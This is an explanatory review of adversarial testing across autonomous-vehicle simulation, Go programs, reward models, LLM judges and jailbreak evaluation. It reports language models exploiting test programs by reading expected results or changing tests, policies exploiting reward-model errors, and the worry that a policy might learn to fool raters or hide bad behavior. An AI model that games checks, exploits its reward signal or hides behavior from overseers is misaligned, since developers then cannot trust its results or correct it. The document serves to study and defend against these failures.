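In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tested a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. Their search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensor readings, and it found a collision in all three scenarios. In two of them, they blamed the pedestrian, who had turned toward the car. In the third, the pedestrian walked almost straight across, but the car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road, and it had little time to react.

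A designer can learn what to fix only from this last collision. The researchers knew their driving program was unsafe, so the experiment is evidence about the search method, not about real cars. They propose counting only collisions the car is responsible for, which requires a formal model of blame. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) confirms that the original method tends to find unavoidable failures and to keep finding the same kinds. When Corso, Du and colleagues built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures.

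### AdvSim

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) starts from recorded traffic and changes how other road users move. It adjusts a vehicle's starting state, acceleration and path curvature within fixed bounds, using a simple model of vehicle motion to keep the result physically possible. It then changes the self-driving car's lidar (laser scanner) readings to match the new positions, including which objects are now hidden. This tests the whole driving system, whereas most earlier searches gave the planning software the true position of every vehicle.

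AdvSim rejects changed paths that would collide with other road users or with the human driver's original path. At least one safe route therefore remains, so any crash the search finds was avoidable in principle. Within these limits, the search maximizes a severity score, which rises if the car's planned path causes a collision, breaks traffic rules, is uncomfortable or differs from the human driver's path. AdvSim treats all permitted behavior as equally plausible, whereas adaptive stress testing would penalize an unusually hard acceleration even if it were permitted.

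Wang, Pun and colleagues generated more than 4,000 scenarios for several driving systems. In one, changing the movement of a bus led the car to hit a crossing pedestrian. The total can include scenarios without a crash, because a plan can score highly just by differing from the human driver's, and a different plan may be the right response to changed traffic. They also report that training on the scenarios made the driving systems safer.

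### Adversarial policies in simulated contests

An adversarial policy is a strategy that an attacker trains to make a particular opponent, the victim, play badly. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) lets the attacker control one player but not directly alter what the victim observes. Similarly, a pedestrian can affect a car's camera image only through physical actions. The victims were simulated robots that had learned by self-play, competing against older versions of their opponents. The attackers trained for less than 3% as long as the victims and knew only the victims' actions.

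In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while an adversarial one won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed one. This runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, although it lost more often to the normal blocker. The adversarial blocker had therefore won by affecting what the runner observed. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of these games, so unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough.

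The attack was less reliable in sumo, where a player that falls over loses immediately. The adversarial wrestlers learned to kneel in the center. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle them, but they did worse than ordinary opponents against two other victims.

Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker reduced the blocker's win rate from 87% to around 10%, and seems to have stopped the runner from getting confused. But Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the improved runner, and by tripping the runner, it won at least as often as the first blocker had.

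### The attack on KataGo

These robots were not superhuman, so their weaknesses might have reflected limited skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. It trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

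The first attack got KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search (looking ahead), and training the attack took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely.

A second attacker, trained against the version with this rule, found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows this attacker's win rate against KataGo without the passing rule. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move.

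| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Search helps but is not a practical defense, because at 10 million visits a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

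The attacker loses to amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals. The attacker beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness, which people can exploit too. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not played during training.

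### Three defenses

KataGo's developer added positions from the ring attack to its training data. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defense and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer. This tested whether the convolutional design had caused the weakness.

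| Defense | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
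| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Same newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. The other attacks all use variants of the ring. People can defend against each variant equally easily, but KataGo's training did not generalize from one to the next.

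The defenses did make KataGo harder to attack. After nine rounds, it lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against. The newly trained attacker still won 81% of games at 512 visits, a superhuman setting, after using less than 5% of the defended program's training computation, but it almost always lost when KataGo searched more. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited how many KataGo could learn from. Tseng and colleagues suggest latent or relaxed adversarial training as ways to find attacks faster.

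The transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports more encouraging results from retraining, which made victims in other games substantially more resilient to adversarial policies from several algorithms. In Go, however, resistance to existing attackers poorly predicted resistance to new ones, so a convincing test has to include an attacker trained against the finished defense.

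### What counts as a fair situation

An attacker in Go may make any legal move, so the rules determine which situations are fair. The passing attack is still debatable because it depends on a computer Go scoring system that gives KataGo no points for territory containing enemy stones, even hopeless ones that human players would normally agree to remove. The ring attack does not depend on this scoring system. Since no perturbation budget applies, Tseng and colleagues judge robustness by whether the program avoids game-losing blunders that a person would not make, how much computation it takes to train a successful attack, and whether more search lets the program overcome its weaknesses.

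Some crashes are unavoidable however well the car drives. This is partly why Gleave and colleagues studied only games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A driving test therefore needs to check both of Christiano's conditions for a catastrophe, that the situation is plausible and that the car made a bad decision.

Each method relies on its own assumptions about what is plausible. Koren and colleagues assume that pedestrians on average walk straight ahead, whatever the car does, but acknowledge that real pedestrians may react to it. A different model of pedestrians might make another collision the most likely one. According to *AuthSim* (2025), most adversarial generators of driving scenarios have focused on raising the collision rate, and concern about the scenarios' authenticity has grown.

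Like renderers, driving simulators can have flaws and gaps that plausibility rules don't correct. Importance sampling gives the failure rate only for the simulator's distribution of situations, which may not match real traffic. Leclerc and colleagues could check their renderings by rebuilding scenes in a studio, but staging a traffic accident is much harder. In Go, the test is the same as the real game, and other people have since used the ring attack to beat several programs.

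## Optimization against learned classifiers and reward models

Someone who trains an adversarial policy in Go wants the victim to lose. Developers who optimize against a learned score want good outputs, but their search can end in the same kind of failure. Let r(x, y) be the true quality of an output y for an input x, and suppose a learned model scores it as

r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) + e(x, y),

where e is the model's error. Maximizing r̂ favors outputs of high quality, but it also favors outputs whose quality the model overestimates. A search over all possible outputs has no perturbation budget, so it can reach outputs unlike anything in the model's training data, where e may be very large.

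### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, an early demonstration on image classifiers, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for pictures that a network would assign to a class with high confidence. They had hoped for recognizable pictures, but most of the results looked like static or abstract patterns.

"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" uses a program that keeps the highest-scoring picture found so far for each class. At each step, the program randomly alters one of these pictures and runs the result through the classifier. If the new picture scores higher for any class than the current best, it replaces that picture. One version changes pixels independently, which produces static. Another evolves a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position, which produces regular shapes and repeated patterns.

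On MNIST, both versions produced pictures that looked nothing like digits but that the network labeled as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the patterns reached a median confidence of 88.1% across the 1,000 classes, about the same as for natural photographs. Static was less effective, with a median of 21.6%, but it reached at least 99% for 45 classes.

The patterns often contained a feature that distinguishes a class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes, so the region it assigns to baseballs can extend far beyond anything that resembles a photograph. A model that also estimated how likely a picture is to occur could discount these patterns.

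People see no object in these pictures, so the pictures don't meet failure definition (b), which requires a wrong label on a clear input. A classifier that could abstain should do so here. But if someone uses the network's confidence to choose or generate pictures of baseballs, a high score for a meaningless pattern is clearly an error.

Retraining had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues put the fooling images into an extra class, trained a new network and searched for new fooling images. On MNIST, 15 rounds did not help, although by then fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence in the fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new network had partly learned the style of the picture generator. It classified 45 of 70 recognizable pictures made by people with the same kind of generator as fooling images.

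### Goodhart's law and reward models

The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For language models, the measure is often a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. It usually gives the probability that they prefer answer y₁ to y₂ as

1 / (1 + exp(−(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)))).

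A score difference of 1 therefore means the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance of being preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score higher. Overoptimization occurs when the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

Measuring overoptimization requires many reliable judgments of true quality, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer with the higher gold model score as preferred. They used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and evaluated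 the results with the gold model, whose score counts as the true reward.

The experiments used two optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning gradually changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The amount of optimization is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the initial policy π₀:

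KL = E over y ~ π of [ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ].

It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy produces answers that were initially unlikely. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Gao and colleagues write d for √KL and set the initial policy's average reward to zero. The average true reward then closely follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
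R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β describes how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably does not hold for very small changes.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

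### A worked example

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the slope of R is 1 − 0.4d. The true reward therefore peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
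| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

The first ten samples provide almost three quarters of the maximum gain. The decline after the peak is slow, and drawing 60,000 samples loses only 7% of the maximum gain. Losing all of it would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Best-of-n sampling can therefore waste effort, but in this example it can't practically make the policy worse on average than it started.

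Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each step starts from the previous step's policy. In its formula, the reward peaks at distance d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.72) times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reward peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72 and returns to zero at d = 7.39.

Reinforcement learning also needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, so equal KL does not mean equal optimization. The two methods look more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

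### Model size, data and the reason for the decline

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. As reward model size increased, β fell smoothly and α stayed the same for reinforcement learning, while both constants changed smoothly for best-of-n sampling. In the worked example, halving β would double both the peak reward and the distance at which it occurs.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model more. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher level, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL. This is some evidence against the worry that stronger models will find a scorer's errors faster, though it comes from only two model sizes.

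Noise in the proxy can't explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. For answers with proxy score s, the expected true reward is then

s · Var(reward) / (Var(reward) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the reward, a proxy score of 3 corresponds to an expected true reward of 2.4. A higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. For the true reward to fall, the proxy's error must depend on the answer in a way more complicated than this simple noise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

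They distinguished this from a policy deliberately manipulating its reward model. They thought their models were too weak to do that, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgment, so the experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people want. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

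### How far more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a share p of these answers relevant. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the average gain cannot exceed

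σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Two things limit the gain. A policy that stays close to the initial one can't put enough probability on the best answers, which gives the term K. Also, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. Even if the policy always picked the best relevant answer among those 2M, the gain would grow only with the square root of the logarithm of M.

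The ceiling grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.9σ to 5.2σ. Once data are the limiting factor, a developer who doubles the data should increase the KL budget by only log 2, or about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward under best-of-n sampling, while √M explained 80.3%. But log M explained 99.0%, too close to √log M to distinguish the two. For the larger proxies, √log M was more clearly the better fit. The results therefore support the slow growth well but are less conclusive about its exact form.

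The theory is pessimistic in treating the rewards of different answers as independent. Under this assumption, a comparison gives no information about similar answers, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalize. The theory also assumes that developers choose the comparisons without any information about the rewards, which rules out asking people about the policy's latest outputs.

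### Attacks on reward models

Optimization for quality finds a reward model's errors only as a side effect. A search aimed at the errors finds many more, as Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, showed with a method called Adv-RM. It trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that a target reward model R₁ likes and another reward model R₂ strongly dislikes. The attacker's reward is

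R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

T(x) is R₁'s average score for an ordinary model's answers to prompt x. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, and the constant C ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. Since R₁ and R₂ usually agree on ordinary answers, a large disagreement suggests that an answer is unusual and that R₁ is overestimating it.

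The targets were three reward models that did very well on RewardBench, a standard test. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacker's answer to one that people preferred. The table compares the method with ordinary overoptimization (training a policy against the target for three times the optimal duration) and with TextFooler's synonym replacement.

| Target | Adv-RM | Ordinary overoptimization | TextFooler |
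|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83.0% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 78.9% | 17.7% | 17.9% |

Judging by the standard errors, each figure is based on about 50 human judgments, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance. Each target model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter version to answers without punctuation.

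The middle column matters most for the claim that optimization amounts to an attack even when no one intends one. When Bukharin and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' synthetic setup, they found that overoptimized policies often still wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Under a strict criterion (an above-average proxy score and a gold score in the bottom few percent), ordinary overoptimization succeeded on less than 3% of prompts, compared with at least 93% for Adv-RM. Ordinary optimization does find errors, but a weak optimizer that also gains from real quality is a much milder adversary than one trained to find errors.

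Training on the attacks can also improve the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as preferred and an adversarial one as rejected. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as before. The new model's accuracy on RewardBench, the standard test, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so that test would not have revealed the difference.

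Adversarial training took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF, and larger numbers of adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse. The method can't find an error that both reward models share, and it stopped only the attack used in training. In Go, KataGo withstood most of the attackers it had trained against but then lost to a new one.

### Rewording and model judges

Some failures appear without any search for adversarial inputs. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes the examples in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. The changes include paraphrasing text, putting spaces around punctuation marks, adding typos, and appending a meaningless comment to every line of a program. Researchers apply the same kind of semantic change to photographs, except that those changes should preserve the label rather than the ranking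 of two answers.

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, apparently because the model had learned to judge answers by their format as well as their mathematics.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with an added penalty for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. The table compares its accuracy with that of a standard reward model. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

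| Type of prompt | Standard, original | Standard, changed | With penalty, original | With penalty, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy in every category, even though most of the changes were not paraphrases. But it also lowered accuracy on the original examples. For safety prompts, the new model was less accurate than the standard one both before and after the changes, so its smaller drop there is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues designed all the changes by hand without looking at any particular model, and expect attacks tailored to a model to do more damage. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same benchmark to test another training method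 on reward models built from Gemma and Qwen.

Developers also use general language models to judge answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined judges that compare an answer with a known correct one. An answer consisting only of a colon, or of an opening such as "Thought process:", could often get a positive verdict. A policy trained with such a judge can learn to write these openings instead of solutions, even without an attacker.

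A language model used as a judge may also be unreliable at checking attacks on other models. People counted 83.0% of Adv-RM's attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron as successful, but Llama 405B counted only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues think adversarial answers may fool the judges too.

### Exploiting a test program

Much recent training and testing of language models uses programs to decide whether a task is complete, for instance by running tests on code the model wrote. Such a program has no learned errors and gives the same result every time, but it may check something other than what its designer wanted. A model can then pass without doing the task, for example by reading the expected results from a file or changing the tests.

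METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when exploits did not count as successes and more than 270 hours when they did. METR did not consider either figure robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Still, the gap is a factor of about 24, which means that the result depends mostly on how exploits are scored.

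This is evidence that optimization against a score still produces exploits in frontier models, but not that GPT-5.6 Sol can fool a learned reward model. The remedies also differ, since adversarial training can correct a reward model's mistaken scores, while a faulty test program needs a better test, protected files, or someone to review what the model did.

### The argument about helper models

Many plans for aligning advanced AI rely on learned helper models to train or check the main system. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that these plans will fail if the main system can exploit the helpers. It rates the risk by the main system's ability and incentive to do so. The rating is high for reinforcement learning on a reward model, because training rewards the main system for finding the reward model's errors. It is also high for debate and similar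 methods, in which AI systems help people to judge.

The rating is low to medium for imitation learning, where the main system only has to match human examples. It is the same for tools that inspect a finished model, because their results aren't a training signal. But some pressure remains if developers restart or adjust training whenever a tool reports a problem.

FAR AI considers robustness solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if they still make many smaller errors. In 2023, it subjectively estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would be. It therefore preferred research on alignment methods that still work when the helper models they rely on are vulnerable.

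Defenders of RLHF reply that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the current policy gives, and only until the next round of human feedback corrects it. The final product is the policy, so an error in the reward model does no harm if the policy never learned to exploit it. On this view, poor robustness just means developers need more human labels. A limit on KL divergence gives them time to collect these labels by keeping the policy near answers that the reward model can score accurately.

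### Limited optimization

Gao and colleagues' results support the first part of this reply, since moderate optimization improved the true reward before further optimization reduced it. The proxy score continues to rise after the true reward peaks, so developers need an independent measure of quality to know when to stop. Adding a KL penalty to the training objective did not improve the trade-off in these experiments. It had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues note that this result may depend on their training settings.

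A KL limit also has the same weakness as a pixel norm, because it measures the size of a change and not its importance. Suppose the initial policy gives some class of disastrous answers once in a billion times, and training raises this to once in a hundred while leaving everything else in proportion. The KL is then

0.01 · log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · log(0.99) ≈ 0.15,

a small fraction of the 6.25 at the peak of the worked example. Gao and colleagues make the same point in general terms, that small but well-targeted changes can greatly alter behavior within a small KL budget.

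Best-of-n sampling gives a stronger guarantee, because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely. With n = 1,400, the disastrous answers would appear at most about once in 700,000 answers. But this guarantee protects only against failures that are already rare in the initial policy.

Some developers train the policy directly on the preference data instead of using a separate reward model, most commonly with direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Penalizing long answers did not remove the overoptimization. The policy can apparently overfit to a limited set of preferences even without a separate reward model.

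### Fresh human feedback

Gao and colleagues' formula can also be applied to repeated feedback. If developers divide a total distance d into k equal parts and train a new reward model for each, the final true reward is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The highest achievable reward is then k times the peak for a single reward model, which would make fresh feedback extremely effective. But the formula assumes that the distances add and that every new reward model is as good as the first, even though each one has to score a more unusual policy than the last. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption and expect the formula to fail when k is large.

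The retraining experiments support a more cautious view. Two rounds of adversarial training made Bukharin and colleagues' reward models useful for two to three times as many steps, but 15 rounds did not improve Nguyen and colleagues' MNIST network. Neither experiment directly tests RLHF with fresh human labels. Bukharin and colleagues took their training pairs from disagreement between models, and Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the classifier could resist a new search from scratch, which is more than defenders of RLHF need.

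FAR AI accepts that human feedback during training helps, but warns that the main system might exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it, or learn to fool the people giving feedback. Defenders reasonably reply to the first concern that ordinary exploits, such as meaningless or repetitive answers, are easy to notice and make a product worse, so developers have commercial reasons to fix them early. This reply is much weaker for exploits that look like good work.

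How much this matters depends on the stakes. In what Ziegler and colleagues call low-stakes settings, only average quality has to stay high, and the evidence suggests that limited optimization and regular feedback can achieve that. In high-stakes settings, the averages in these experiments are weak evidence about the risk, and correcting the reward model after a failure is too late.

Rewarding bad behavior even briefly could also have a lasting effect, because later corrections might teach the policy to hide the behavior instead of giving it up. Developers could guard against this by restarting from the earlier policy each time they correct the reward model. In each round, they would train the policy against the current reward model and have people rate its answers, moving on only when people approve of the results. The policy they keep would then have received no reward for any error that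 the raters caught. This would require many more human labels than ordinary RLHF, and it would still miss errors the raters didn't notice.

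## Testing language models when any prompt counts

During RLHF, people rate a model's answers to prompts the developers chose. After release, users choose the prompts, and some users want answers the model should refuse to give. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such an answer despite the model's safeguards. Researchers who test for jailbreaks almost always let the attacker send any text, so the unrestricted threat model is the norm.

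*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why these tests have no perturbation budget. Image researchers used a norm to limit changes to an image so that its original label stayed correct. But instructions for building a weapon are unacceptable whatever the prompt was, as in failure definition (c), so there is no natural limit on the prompt.

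Whether harmful text counts as a failure still depends on the prompt. If every prompt that led to harmful text were a valid attack, an attacker could succeed by asking a model to repeat a harmful passage, and would learn nothing from the output. A judge who sees only the output can't tell this apart from a real failure. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is no universal standard for which prompts count as valid attacks.

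Harm has no formal definition either. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says he doesn't know how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. Non-experts also struggle to judge this, since they can't tell whether the instructions would work.

Automatic search is weaker for text than for images because a word can only be replaced by another word, not changed slightly in the direction of the gradient as a pixel can. Rando and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that people found worse failures than automatic methods did, though automatic attackers may have improved since. Defenders therefore can't rely on automatic search to find strong attacks to train against.

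Testers also lose a way to check their evaluations. An image attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, because the attacker can swap in another picture. If a defense survives one, the evaluation is probably faulty. With language models, even unrestricted attacks may fail unless testers do a lot of manual work, so a failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor. Carlini says he can find out in two days whether an image defense works, but doubts that anyone knows how to do this for a language model. He acknowledges that text may be easier to defend, because there are fewer possible inputs than with images.

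### From refusal phrases to model judges

Early tests searched the model's output for typical refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack, even if the answer was useless. Yang Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, credits the 2024 benchmark StrongREJECT with showing that many jailbreaks with high success rates were "empty", meaning the model didn't refuse but its answer had little content.

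Most researchers now use a language model as the judge. *HarmBench* (2024) standardized such tests and compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. It came with a classifier trained to recognize harmful answers. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), this classifier agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does. Other researchers give a general language model written instructions for judging.

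The judge is only a proxy for the criterion that researchers care about. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the criterion and treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. This probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack. Two success rates are comparable only if they accurately estimate comparable probabilities.

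Published rates often fail the first condition. For example, an attack that works on 1% of independent tries has a success rate of 1% if each request gets one try, but 63% if each request gets 100 tries and any success counts.

### How often judges agree with people

Studies often report agreement between two raters as Cohen's kappa, (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of cases on which the raters agree and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when they always agree. If each rater calls 90% of answers safe at random, they agree on 82% of answers, but kappa is about 0.

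Some recent papers report good agreement between judges and people. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.81 to 0.84 between its judge and people who labeled answers in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi as safe or unsafe. *Chain of Risk* (2026), using only 80 examples, reports a kappa of 0.74 for final answers and found that its judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another.

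Other studies found large differences between judges. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recently released judges gave success rates about 30% apart on two of the tested models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognized explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) found only moderate correlations between judges and warns against treating any single judge's success rate as the truth.

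Yang Gao compared four judges on 596 outputs from HarmBench. Three people labeled each output, and a majority called 270 outputs (45%) harmful. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that people also called harmful, and recall is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flagged. The last column is calculated from precision, recall and the number of harmful outputs.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate by this judge |
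|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The success rate for the same outputs therefore ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The three general models are small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so leading models may do much better. The judges were also easy to mislead, as in the earlier experiments on optimizing against judges.

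The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected human labels for 6,642 outputs from four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four judges did only slightly better than chance. When the researchers asked directly for harmful content, the HarmBench classifier judged between 45% and 58% of the answers correctly, depending on the model.

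These figures aren't comparable with the kappas above. People labeled only outputs that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged. This excludes plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and keeps the StrongREJECT judge's false positives, which other judges may share. The labelers also counted any attempt to comply as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked. A judge that checks for usable information would disagree with them on those answers without being wrong.

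A reported success rate counts flagged outputs, so errors on them matter most. For several kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and wrong. A vote among judges can't correct mistakes they share, just as adding human labelers doesn't help when a picture misleads everyone.

### What false positives do to a success rate

Let p be the true attack success rate, r the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The reported rate is then

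R = r · p + f · (1 − p).

In Yang Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier flagged 263 of the 270 harmful outputs and 52 of the 326 harmless ones, so r is 97.4% and f is about 16%. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 1,000 requests. The classifier flags about 49 of these and about 152 of the 950 harmless outputs, so the reported success rate is 20% instead of 5%. A defense that stopped the attack completely would appear to lower the rate only from 20% to 16%. The error is much smaller at a true rate of 50%, where the reported rate is 57%.

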